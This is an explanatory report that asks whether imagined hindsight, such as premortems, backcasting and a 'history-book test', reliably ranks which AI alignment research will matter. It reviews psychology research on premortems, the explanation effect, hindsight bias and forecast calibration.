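# Does imagined hindsight reliably judge which alignment research will matter?

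## What is imagined hindsight, and how is it used to choose research?

Imagined hindsight means judging a plan by pretending to know its outcome and explaining how that outcome came about. Managers use it to find weak points in projects, and governments use it to plan policy. Some funders and researchers in artificial intelligence use it to decide what to fund or work on.

Suppose a funder has money for one of two projects in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. One team wants to reverse-engineer what a neural network computes from its internal parts, which is called mechanistic interpretability. The other wants to build tests that catch dangerous behaviour by watching what a model does. The funder can't tell from the proposals which project will matter more, so she imagines that it is 2040, very capable AI has arrived, things have gone well, and a historian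 has written about how it happened. She asks herself which project the historian would mention. She pictures a chapter on interpretability and only a footnote on the tests, so she funds interpretability.

This may be a sensible way to decide, but she may have learned only which project makes the better story. Most of the evidence for imagined hindsight comes from other uses of it, so its relevance here depends on how closely those uses resemble hers.

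### The exercises

The basic technique is prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future outcome has already happened and explaining why it did. The question changes from "what might go wrong?" to "what went wrong?". Bob Sutton's management book *Scaling Up Excellence*, in a passage reprinted by Farnam Street, gives the usual rationale, which Sutton takes from the organisational theorist Karl Weick. People find it easier to picture the detailed causes of one outcome than to picture several outcomes and explain each. They also put more effort into explaining an event they treat as finished, because it feels more concrete and more likely.

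The best-known version is the premortem, a planning exercise in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and lists the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it. McDermott (2023) remembers Klein running one at a project kickoff some twenty years earlier. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, gives these steps:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
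3. For a few minutes everyone works alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, above all the reasons they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, and they keep going round until the group has a record of them all.
5. After the session the project manager goes through the list and looks for changes that would make the plan stronger.

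One of Klein's cases shows that a premortem helps by giving people permission to say what they already know. A team was preparing software for military air-campaign planners. During the premortem, a member who had sat silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours on some laptops in the field, when users needed quick answers. The developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team switched to the shortcut, and the project went well.

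Any candour a premortem adds to a team's discussion helps the funder only weakly with her choice. She may be working alone. She also most needs to know which techniques future AI systems will call for, and even a candid colleague couldn't tell her that, because nobody knows yet.

Klein's procedure assumes only failure. Other people run the same exercise but assume success. This is the success frame, which some researchers call a preparade. In Sutton's version, half the team imagines a disaster a year from now and the other half imagines a great success. Everyone writes down causes or a full story, and the team uses both sets of reasons to improve the plan.

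Writers on AI risk also use both frames. Holden Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* mentions that he had written one story in which humanity stumbles into an AI catastrophe and two in which it avoids one. *What success looks like* (Hobbhahn, Räuker, Mühlhäuser and colleagues, 2022) sketches six ways the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, could go well. In one, AI systems are in wide commercial use by 2040 when a finance firm's system sets off a stock market crash. The public outcry leads to strict regulation, and the resulting delay gives alignment researchers time to find better solutions. The paper also lists "catalysts", factors that could plausibly cause such successes, from international treaties and whistleblower protection to benchmarks and information security. It quotes Karnofsky, who helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy at the time,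 as saying that a convincing vision of this kind could be worth billions of dollars in philanthropic money.

Backcasting also begins from a good outcome, but it produces a chain of events leading back to the present. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed it for studying changes 20 to 100 years ahead, with environment and development problems in mind. The UK government's worksheet *Backcasting* (2024) describes a workshop version that takes about four and a half hours. Participants receive a description of a preferred future and list how it differs from the present. They build a timeline backwards from that future, asking at each point what had to happen first to make the next event possible, and pick out the events essential to reaching it. Then they sort those events by whether they have full, partial or no control over them, and plan what to do about each.

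New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) recommends the technique but gives two warnings, which also apply to the funder. People can be over-optimistic even when they work backwards. They should also map the range of possible futures in a separate exercise first, or the future they want may be a simple projection of today. The funder skipped that step and pictured a single 2040, probably one in which the research that excites people now had paid off.

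What she did has no standard name, so this report calls it the "history-book test". It means ranking research by how prominently one imagines a future history would credit it. The test seems to have no founding text or agreed procedure and is more a habit of thought than a method, but people have written down several versions of it. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts, asking them to imagine a world in which the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and then asking, "In this world, what did we do to prevent the catastrophe?" A user of the prediction site Manifold posted the question *In 2025, what 2019-2022 work of AI safety will I think was most significant?*, defining "significant" as having contributed most to progress in alignment and safety. The user admitted that this was very subjective, and offered a paper on AI safety via debate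 as a possible answer for 2016 to 2019.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed the most literal version. *Intellectual Prestige Futures* describes markets in assets that pay out according to how historians in the distant future rate a present-day researcher, or a single article or book. Hanson concedes that those historians would know the present less well than people living in it, but argues that they would know much better which lines of thought had turned out fruitful. Compound interest would pay for a great deal of their time, since one dollar at a yearly return of 7 percent becomes a million in 204 years. In his follow-up, *More Academic Prestige Futures*, he also hopes that today's prices would come to influence who gets jobs and grants. Under Hanson's scheme somebody would eventually check the predictions, whereas the funder has to imagine the future verdict herself.

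### Three different jobs

People use these exercises for three purposes, and they often switch between them without noticing. The first is to find causes of failure or success that nobody had thought of or mentioned. The second is to estimate how likely an outcome is. The third is to rank options, which is what the funder wants.

The premortem is mainly a tool for producing reasons. Klein claims that prospective hindsight makes people 30 percent better at identifying reasons for future outcomes. Whether or not that claim holds up, it is only about identifying reasons. *What does success look like*, an essay on AI strategy, likewise recommends picturing success because it helps people notice gaps in their current approach.

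All three uses appear in the scenarios of Hobbhahn and colleagues or in the discussion of them. The catalysts they list serve as reasons. Their verdicts on the scenarios are estimates of likelihood. For instance, they consider the story of the crash and the regulation somewhat unlikely, but more likely than a world where alignment proves easy. In the comments, a reader reasonably asked whether the catalysts were listed in rough order of importance, which shows how easily a list of causes can be read as a ranking.

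Evidence that an exercise does one of these jobs well is not evidence that it does the others. Suppose prospective hindsight doubles the number of good reasons people can give for a project's success. If it does this equally for both of the funder's projects, her ranking of them stays the same. Her estimates of their chances of success could even become less accurate, because all the new reasons favor success. And even if the exercise gave her a perfectly accurate estimate of the chance of a good 2040, say 60 percent, she still wouldn't know which project would help bring it about.

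### Why the value of alignment research is hard to observe

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, defines an AI system as aligned if it acts in keeping with the values of a particular person or organisation, or of all humanity. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Some of its results show up quickly. A company that trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can measure whether the model then follows instructions better. But much of the field aims to prevent disasters with systems more capable than any that existed when the research began. If that research succeeds, the disaster doesn't happen, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the research. Many projects will also have contributed to whatever methods developers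 end up using, some of them mainly by showing that an idea didn't work.

Judging research by the credit it receives can misrepresent how much difference it made. Credited contribution is the importance that later accounts assign to a piece of work. Counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. Suppose one team publishes an important safety technique in March, and a rival team would have published the same technique in June. Historians may give the first team a chapter, but its counterfactual contribution is that the technique arrived three months earlier. Credit can also understate a contribution. A group that thinks of a way to make risky systems more powerful, and decides not to publish it, may change the course of events but get no credit from historians.

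Hanson saw this problem in his own proposal. As a first step, he would pay several teams of historians to rank intellectual works from centuries ago, compare their rankings, and look for methods that measure "actual (or counterfactual) impact". He would also prefer them to rate how influential a person should have been if listeners had been fairer, so that success in academic politics doesn't count. This differs from both actual and counterfactual impact, and is not obviously easier to agree on.

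A funder should care about counterfactual contribution, because her grant can only matter by changing what happens. But the history-book test, taken literally, is about who gets credit, so she could forecast the history book perfectly and still fund the wrong team.

### What "reliable" would require

Three terms from the study of forecasting help in saying how good a judge of research is.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the funder gives each of ten projects a 70 percent chance of producing a useful tool, and seven of them do, her forecasts for that group are well calibrated.

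Discrimination is the ability to give higher scores to projects that later matter than to those that don't. Suppose she gave 8 and 5 to two projects that later mattered, and 6, 4 and 2 to three that didn't. Pairing each success with each failure gives six pairs, and the success has the higher score in five, so her discrimination is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average. A judge can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. In a field where a tenth of projects matter, someone who says "10 percent" about every project is perfectly calibrated, but the scores don't help anyone choose between projects. A judge who gives every success 90 percent and every failure 80 percent ranks them perfectly but is far too confident about the failures.

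The base rate is the share of all candidate projects that turn out to matter. If 5 of 100 projects will matter, the base rate is 5 percent. When the base rate is low, even a good test can select mostly projects that won't matter. Suppose the funder's imagined history includes 4 of the 5 projects that will matter and 19 of the 95 that won't. Only 4 of those 23 projects will matter, so each has about a 17 percent chance. That is more than three times the base rate, but about five out of six of the projects she picks still won't matter.

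Discrimination matters most when choosing between two projects. But doing better than chance isn't enough, because researchers already rank projects without imagining a future historian. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, for example, Critch scored existing fields of AI research on how much he thought work in them might help reduce existential risk. Imagined hindsight is reliable in the sense that matters to a funder only if it ranks projects better than this ordinary forward-looking judgment does when the same people use both. Otherwise, an expert who uses imagined hindsight may rank projects better than a novice who doesn't, simply because of the expert's knowledge.

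In a fair test, researchers would give funders a set of proposals and have each funder score a random half by plain judgment and the other half by the history-book test. Years later, judges who don't know which method produced which score would assess what each project had contributed. Nobody appears to have done this for alignment research. The closest available evidence comes from business teams and students doing premortems, scientists and grant panels trying to spot important work, and alignment researchers whose past picks are now a few years old. Even the fair test's result would depend on what researchers decided at the start to have the judges measure. If the judges measured credit, they would be using the history-book test's own standard, and it could pass without having helped anyone fund the research that makes a difference.

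## Does assuming the outcome help people think of more and better reasons?

Assuming an outcome often helps people think of more reasons for it, but it is less clear whether the reasons are better. The best evidence that they are comes from a single experiment with defence professionals. A widely repeated figure in favour of the premortem comes from a misquotation.

### The 30 percent figure

According to *The premortem*, a short review of research on the technique, people gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when they considered that it might. That figure comes from Mitchell, Russo and Pennington's 1989 paper *Back to the future*. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess how good the reasons were.

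Klein's 2007 article cites no other research, and it changes the result. Klein writes that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The word "correctly" makes this a much bigger claim than saying that people list more reasons. Suppose a planner normally lists 10 reasons why a project might fail, and 4 turn out to be right. With prospective hindsight she lists 13. If the three extra reasons are all wrong, she still has 4 right, and the share that are right drops from 40 percent to 31 percent. If the extra reasons are all right, she has 7, a gain of 75 percent. The count rises by the same amount in both cases. To find out which had happened, someone would have to wait for the project to end and then establish what caused the result.

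Later writers have repeated the claim, sometimes in a stronger form. A reprint of Klein's article in the *HBR Guide to Project Management* keeps the original sentence. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) drops the word "correctly" but still claims a 30 percent better ability to identify reasons. A health paper, *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, says prospective hindsight improves "the accuracy of identifying future outcomes" by 30 percent. That is a claim about forecasting, which the 30 percent result doesn't support because it was a count of reasons. A funder who had read only the health paper might wrongly expect that imagining 2040 would make her predictions about 2040 30 percent more accurate.

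It also matters which part of the exercise produces the extra reasons. Telling people that a plan has failed makes them look back on the event and removes any doubt about the outcome. In principle, an exercise could do either without the other. A planner can look ahead to a failure she treats as certain, or look back from 2040 without knowing how things went. *The premortem* emphasizes certainty, describing the 1989 comparison as one between an event that has certainly happened and one that may happen.

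If people think of more reasons mainly because they treat an outcome as certain, the history-book test makes the wrong outcome certain. The funder choosing between interpretability and behavioural tests treats it as certain that the world of 2040 went well. She may therefore think of more reasons why it did, such as a treaty, a lucky technical discovery or a well-timed scandal. But she has left open whether either of her two projects contributed. To think of more reasons why a project would succeed or fail, she would have to treat that project's success or failure as certain, and then do the same for the other project.

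### More reasons than what?

Almost any structured exercise might beat doing nothing, so the useful studies compare the premortem with another way of finding problems. Researchers at Michigan Technological University ran two laboratory experiments comparing it with a similar method, the worst-case scenario method. In one, 72 people from university organisations evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and there was no significant difference between the methods in the number of reasons or solutions people produced. In the other, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, some alone and some in groups, and those using the premortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons.

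The result may be mixed because people who know a plan well can already list most of its problems, so a premortem adds little. If so, a premortem could still help the funder, since research proposals from other people's fields are usually unfamiliar. But this is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the use of groups. In any case, a premortem's advantage over asking people to picture the worst case looks small and unreliable.

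Other experiments have compared how much the exercises change people's confidence. This is weaker evidence about reasons, but it gives some idea of what assuming failure adds. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students judge a plan for responding to the H1N1 flu epidemic. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018), a business-school project on premortems, lists the five conditions as a premortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a critique and a control. According to *The premortem*, imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or cons alone. When the students then came up with solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

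Students in the cons-only group also had to look only for faults, but their confidence dropped less than the premortem group's, which suggests that assuming failure does more than point people at problems. Veinott and colleagues credit both the certainty of the failure and the focus on reasons for it. Still, a vivid but mistaken reason could lower someone's confidence as much as a correct one, so the drop alone doesn't show whether the lower confidence is more accurate. Klein was also testing his own technique.

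*Premortem*, a smaller study by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, also tested imagined success. They showed 53 students an email from their university's IT department that gave them five days, after a possible security breach, to change their passwords or lose access to the network. One group imagined that this plan had failed completely and gave reasons, a second imagined that it had succeeded completely and gave reasons, and a third did an unrelated filler task. All the students rated their confidence in the plan and their understanding of it from 0 to 100, before and after the task.

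Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two. The students who explained a success also wrote down reasons, but they did not differ reliably from those doing the filler task. So the larger drop seems to come from explaining failure, not just from the effort of explaining. But the groups averaged fewer than 20 students each, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of explaining a success.

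In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues compared people doing a premortem alone with people doing one in a group. They found no significant difference in confidence or understanding. This is mildly encouraging for a funder who works alone, but the sample is too small to show that the two work equally well. Like Klein, they also go beyond their results when they conclude in their poster that a small change in procedure "led to better idea generation". The students wrote down reasons and solutions, but the researchers report results for confidence and understanding, and leave reasons and solutions as outcomes for future studies.

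### Are the reasons any good?

*The premortem* describes an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) that did measure quality. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team learned either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming, then spent 45 minutes on the same problem. In the scenario, a navy had a torpedo with a contact fuse, which goes off when it hits something, and wanted to add a proximity fuse, which goes off when it gets close. The teams had to identify the risks and recommend changes to the plan.

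A panel of senior faculty scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. They rated every risk for creativity and plausibility, and every proposed change for creativity and usefulness. A risk or change counted as "quality" only if it scored above 70 on both scales. The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes.

Gallop and colleagues had based the scenario on a real project whose planners had missed some "black swans", their term for risks that are hard to predict and potentially catastrophic. The panel also checked whether any of a team's risks matched the missed ones, and the premortem teams again did better. Of all the measures in these experiments, this one comes closest to testing Klein's claim, because it compares people's reasons with what went wrong in an actual case.

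There are three reasons for caution. The panel judged each team's output, and the 101 participants formed only 17 to 25 teams of four to six, or roughly ten teams for each technique. The premortem also may not have done better on every measure. The abstract of *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018), the dissertation on this work, reports that the premortem was superior to brainstorming "in three of the hypothesis tests". Finally, a team could match the historical case by listing the right risk without identifying it as the one to worry about. Identifying it is closer to what the funder has to do when she decides which of two projects deserves money.

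It is also unclear how much of the gain came from imagining the future. Gallop and colleagues think the premortem worked partly by overcoming "deliberate ignorance" and by helping team members bring in different points of view. According to the dissertation's abstract, the technique also makes it safe for people to criticise one another, question assumptions and share information. These benefits come from people speaking candidly to each other, so a panel of grant reviewers might get more of them than a funder working alone.

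The torpedo engineers had another advantage. People had been building fuses for a long time, so someone on a team could plausibly know the mechanism that had caused trouble in the real project. Nobody has that kind of experience with future AI systems.

Researchers could apply the same design to science funding by giving people an old grant proposal and comparing the reasons they list with what later happened to the project. The main difficulty would be finding experts who know enough to judge the proposal but do not remember how the project turned out.

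*Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, a case report by Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, describes two premortems conducted outside the laboratory by a six-person team. The team was designing a device that people in rural areas could borrow from a library to reach a computer tutor by video. The two sessions took about an hour and a half in total. The first produced 17 possible failures and 15 solutions, and the second produced 13 failures and 18 solutions. Of the 33 solutions, 15 were new to everyone on the team.

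Some of the failures were obvious, such as a lost charger, but others exposed an assumption. When someone suggested that a librarian might make the device sound difficult to use, the team realised that it had only dealt with lenders who already believed in the tutoring programme. An interpretability team might similarly discover that it had only imagined engineers who wanted to use its tools.

The team had no comparison group, so another hour and a half of ordinary discussion might have done as well. The members also decided for themselves which ideas were new. Bettin and colleagues warn that the technique can't guarantee a complete list, and that in high-hazard work it should complement more deliberate methods and not replace them. Preventing disasters with very capable AI is surely high-hazard work.

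Whenever someone read out a failure during the sessions, the others raised their hands if they had written it down too. The number of hands shows how many people thought of a problem, but it may be a poor measure of how serious the problem is. A premortem is also supposed to bring out the failures that only one person notices.

### The frame changes which reasons people give

People who imagine a failure also tend to explain it differently from people who imagine a success. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. The participants predicted basketball play-offs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Depending on the condition, they then imagined a bad outcome, a good one (the preparade) or an outcome not specified as good or bad, and listed at least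 two reasons for it. Some studies also included a group that skipped this step.

People who did a premortem more often blamed things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less often their own skill or effort. The difference was clearest when they were compared with people who did a preparade. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving bias, because people excuse themselves for failures that haven't happened yet.

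The result means that a longer list is not a neutral sample of the things that could matter. Any reason on it might still be true, since basketball predictions do fail through bad luck. A researcher doing a premortem on her own agenda may write that companies ignored the results, or that AI systems changed too fast, and never write that the central idea was wrong. If she imagines success instead, she may give too much credit to her team's insight and too little to luck. The funder has less to excuse, since neither project is hers, but she should still imagine the same outcome for both. If she explains how interpretability succeeded and how the behavioural tests failed, she will be comparing two different kinds of list.

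### Do better lists lead to better results?

Few researchers have followed a plan through to see whether a premortem improved it. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 members of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps at Michigan Technological University worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of evaluating plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made significantly fewer errors. They took no longer overall.

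Because every team used both methods, the result can't be due to the better teams happening to get the premortem. It also concerns what the cadets did, while most of the other studies measured only what people wrote or felt. But a field challenge suits a premortem about as well as any setting could. The cadets could see the obstacle, change the plan on the spot and soon find out whether it worked. An alignment researcher may wait years for a result, and the conditions that decide it may not exist yet when she makes her plan. The reduced fixation may carry over best, since sticking too long with one approach is a familiar problem in research too.

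Other evidence on performance is weaker. Dickinson reports that Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford (2017) studied 187 undergraduates in six classes. Teams that held a premortem became better at seeing things from one another's point of view and took early steps to improve their results. That is encouraging, but taking early steps is not the same as getting better results. In the experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, people could act on their reasons, for example by doing research or updating a prediction, but those who had done a premortem were no more likely to do so than anyone else. The difference might be because the cadets were working in teams on a shared plan they were about to carry out, whereas many of Gandhi's participants were online workers making sports predictions.

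### One plan or two

In all of these experiments, people worked on one plan, prediction or goal at a time, whereas the funder would have to run the exercise on several competing plans and use the results to choose between them.

Suppose she does a premortem on each of her two projects and thinks of 14 reasons why the interpretability work failed and 9 why the behavioural tests did. She can't conclude that the tests are less likely to fail, because she may have read more about interpretability and so find it easier to imagine how it goes wrong. Many of the reasons will appear on both lists. For example, if the AI systems of 2040 work very differently from today's, a tool for reading the insides of current networks and a set of tests written for current behaviour may both be useless.

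She can act on some of the reasons. If she imagined that the behavioural tests failed because no company would run them, she could ask the team to find a willing company before she pays for the rest. That improves the proposal, which is how Klein meant the premortem to be used, and it might even reverse her preference between the two proposals. But her preference would then depend on how likely she thinks each remaining reason is and how much damage it would do, and the length of the list wouldn't help her judge either.

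## Does it make people's confidence more accurate?

To weigh the reasons on her two lists, the funder has to judge how likely each one is, and imagined hindsight affects such judgments. People who imagine a plan failing usually become less confident in it. Psychologists widely recommend the premortem for lowering confidence because planners tend to be overconfident, but the lower confidence is an improvement only if it is more accurate.

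Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten plans an 80 percent chance of success, then does a premortem on each and lowers her estimates to 60 percent. If five of the plans succeed, the premortems made her more accurate, because her estimates went from 30 points too high to 10 points too high. But if nine succeed, she became less accurate, going from 10 points too low to 30 points too low.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared difference between each forecast and its result, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The forecaster's score improves from 0.34 to 0.26 with five successes, but worsens from 0.10 to 0.18 with nine. Lowering her forecast helps if such plans succeed less than 70 percent of the time, the midpoint between her two forecasts, and hurts if they succeed more often.

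There is some reason to think that lowering people's confidence will make it more accurate. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, describe the usual pattern when people answer general-knowledge questions and say how sure they are. When they say they are 70 percent sure, they are right about 60 percent of the time. When they say 90 percent, they are right about 75 percent of the time, and when they say they are certain, about 80 percent. Most of these people would be more accurate if they lowered their confidence by a few points. Whether the funder would be depends on how often projects like hers turn out to matter, which she doesn't know. If she gives a project a 10 percent chance of mattering and a premortem brings her down to 5, she may have corrected an error or talked herself out of a good long shot.

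### The explanation effect

Imagining a success can instead make people think it more likely. In what is called the explanation effect, people judge an outcome more probable after explaining how it could come about. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, trace the effect to a 1977 experiment in which Ross and colleagues gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and had them write explanations of why a patient might later have done something specific, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. The participants knew that the event was hypothetical, but they still came to think the patient more likely to do it. Later researchers, including Tešić and Hahn, treat the effect as well established.

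Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even when people don't write an explanation for it. In *The effect of imagining an event on expectations for the event* (1978), Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. Some students also explained the imagined victory, which made no further difference. A second experiment, with 93 students, was more mixed. Students who imagined a good season for a champion college football team were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record.

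One of Hirt and Markman's experiments effectively used prospective hindsight. Early in the 1993 baseball season, they recruited 115 people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the sport and gave them 15 minutes to read about the seven teams in one division. One group then imagined that the season had ended with the Montreal Expos in first place, and wrote down any evidence that might explain it. On average, they put the Expos' chance of winning at 69 percent. People who had read the same material but explained nothing put it at 46 percent. Among those who explained an Expos win, people who knew more about baseball gave lower estimates, so knowledge may reduce the effect. But alignment experts know about today's systems, and they may know little more than anyone else about those of 2040.

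The same evidence can lead people to opposite conclusions, depending on what they explain. In another experiment, Hirt and Markman gave students information about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, including each man's answers to a test of how much he liked taking risks. The two men's answers were equally risky, so the material showed no link between risk-taking and success. Students who had explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters estimated a correlation of 0.65, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a perfect mismatch. Those who had explained why risk-takers might make worse ones estimated −0.17, and those who explained nothing estimated 0.32. All three groups were about equally confident in their estimates, so students could not have detected their errors from how certain they felt.

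This is a direct problem for the history-book test. When the funder pictures the historian's chapter on interpretability, she will probably think interpretability is more likely to matter. If she had happened to picture a chapter on behavioural tests, she would have raised her estimate for those instead. Her ranking may have changed even though she has learned nothing new about either project.

Psychologists have two main accounts of why explaining an outcome makes people more confident in it. In the first, explaining the outcome brings arguments for it to mind, and people mistake the ease of recalling those arguments for a sign that the outcome is likely. Koehler's review of these experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), puts more weight on the fact that people explain an outcome by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it fits what they know.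 Koehler argues that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. If that is right, careful wording won't remove the problem from prospective hindsight, because the technique consists of assuming the outcome.

Hirt and Markman also had some participants explain two versions of the same outcome, one more extreme than the other. These participants still mostly remembered facts that favoured that outcome, but their forecasts no longer leaned towards it. So the lean can't come only from remembering a one-sided set of arguments, which counts against the simplest version of the first account.

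### Does it matter that the future is in the past tense?

If supposing the outcome produces the effect, the backward-looking part of the exercise may add nothing. Evidence on this comes from research on hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was.

In an experiment described in Fischhoff's *Hindsight* (1974), people read a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group did not learn how the war ended. Four other groups each read a different ending, presented as true, and judged how likely it had been. Reading an ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it, whether or not it was the real one. It also changed which facts they thought important. People who read that the Gurkhas had won gave the most weight to the British soldiers' suffering from heat and cold, which seemed fairly unimportant to those who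 knew no ending. When Fischhoff asked other participants to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, they mostly couldn't.

The people who didn't know how the war ended were judging it a century and a half later, but Fischhoff thought they were in much the same position as observers at the time. He tested this more generally in five further experiments, where he varied whether possible outcomes lay in the past or in the future. This made no difference to how likely people thought the outcomes were.

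So an uncertain event seems about as likely to people whether they look back at it or forward to it, and their estimate rises when they take one outcome as given. Suppose one funder asks "Which of these projects will have mattered by 2040?" and another asks "It is 2040; which of these projects mattered?" If neither has settled on an answer, their probabilities should be about the same. Once one of them writes a history in which interpretability mattered, that funder's judgments change. These experiments tested only probability judgments, so they don't show whether looking back helps people think of more reasons.

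The funder knows she is pretending, so she can't have hindsight bias proper, which requires people to believe that the outcome really happened. But part of what produces the bias also applies to her. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) divide it into three beliefs: "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". The second depends on how well people can explain the event, and the more coherent the story, the stronger the bias. An argument by Dawes that they cite helps to explain why. People looking ahead can appreciate that many causes may lead to many outcomes, but when they look back, they fix on the one outcome that occurred, look for its causes and forget how much was chance.

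The history-book test encourages this habit. Before writing the historian's account, the funder may see that a good 2040 could come about through interpretability, behavioural tests, regulation, slow technical progress or luck, in many combinations. Afterwards, she has one 2040 and a few causes that lead neatly to it. Roese and Vohs also warn that people often settle on the first explanation that occurs to them, and hers is likely to be the research she has read most about.

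Real hindsight could also mislead her later, when she tries to find out whether her method worked. In a study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. Unless the funder writes down her scores at the time, she may wrongly remember in 2040 that she backed the right project.

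### What failure and success do to confidence

The largest test of premortems and confidence is the set of studies by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer on sports predictions, health goals and anagrams. In all but the health study, the researchers paid participants according to their results. Depending on the study, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 10, guessed which quarter of the group they would finish in, or predicted how many of 20 anagrams they would solve.

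People who did a premortem were less confident, most clearly when compared with people who imagined success. Gandhi and colleagues (*Academy of Management Proceedings*, 2022) describe this as reducing overconfidence. But the premortem may have lowered confidence, imagining success may have raised it, or both. The reported result is also about how well people expected to do. To show that one group was more accurate, the researchers would have to compare its members' expectations with how well they did.

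People did not choose which exercise they did, and those who did a premortem were no more likely than the others to take action to improve their results. So the groups in each study presumably had about the same chances of doing well. If their average confidence still differed, they can't all have been right. The premortem group may have been the most accurate, as one would expect if people start out overconfident, but it may instead have become underconfident.

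The lower confidence may also do little to help people tell good projects from bad ones. People doing a premortem tended to blame outside causes, such as bad luck, that threaten most projects. They mentioned causes within a team's control less, though those are more likely to differ between good and bad projects.

If a premortem uncovers a fault and the team fixes it, the plan has a better chance of success than before, and confidence should go back up, as it did in the flu-plan experiment once the students had come up with solutions. A funder who asks for changes to a proposal should therefore judge the revised version afresh instead of keeping the lower estimate she wrote down during the exercise.

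### Imagined futures are generic

Imagined futures also tend to be more stereotyped than memories. Kane, Van Boven and McGraw (2012), in *Prototypical prospection*, asked 38 students to sketch a tropical holiday, either one they had taken a year ago or one they would take in a year. Other people then compared pairs of sketches, one past and one future, without knowing how the two differed. They picked the future holiday as more typical 59 percent of the time.

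Kane and colleagues got similar results with other methods. In one experiment, 56 students described three homeless people they had met in the past year or might meet in the next. Those who described future meetings rated the three people as more alike, and closer to an average homeless person. In another, 73 people described three occasions when they had ordered pizza or might order it, and the future occasions were again more alike. The future occasions also seemed more typical, but that difference was too small to be reliable.

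These are small studies of everyday events, and the differences are modest. Whether they apply to 2040 depends on what causes the differences. Kane and colleagues think that real events constrain what people picture when they look back, while people who look ahead fall back on their general idea of what such an event is like. If so, writing about 2040 in the past tense won't help, because the funder has no memories of 2040 to constrain her. She will probably fall back on a familiar story of scientific discovery, with a brilliant insight, a well-known laboratory and a problem that everybody had underestimated. Interpretability fits that story better than a set of tests that engineers quietly ran for fifteen years, even if the tests prevented more harm.

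Generic futures may also feel more likely than they should. Kane and colleagues found that students had an easier time thinking of their next visit to the dentist than recalling their last one. If people take ease as a sign of likelihood, a stock story about 2040 will seem more likely because it comes to mind easily.

### Looking for reasons against

Just telling people about these biases may not help much. Koriat and colleagues cite research in which neither urging people to work harder nor warning them about hindsight bias reduced it. The bias did shrink when people wrote a short account of how they would have explained an event that hadn't happened.

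Koriat and colleagues tested a similar remedy for overconfidence. They asked 73 volunteers questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. For a second set of questions, they first wrote down all the reasons they could find for and against each answer and rated each reason's strength. Their average confidence exceeded the share of questions they got right by about 9 percentage points on the first set and about 3 points on the second. Because the questions had known answers, the smaller gap shows that their confidence became more accurate, not just lower.

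In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason against their answer improved people's calibration, though less than the full lists had. Writing a reason in favour had no effect, and Koriat and colleagues suggest that people were already thinking of such reasons unprompted.

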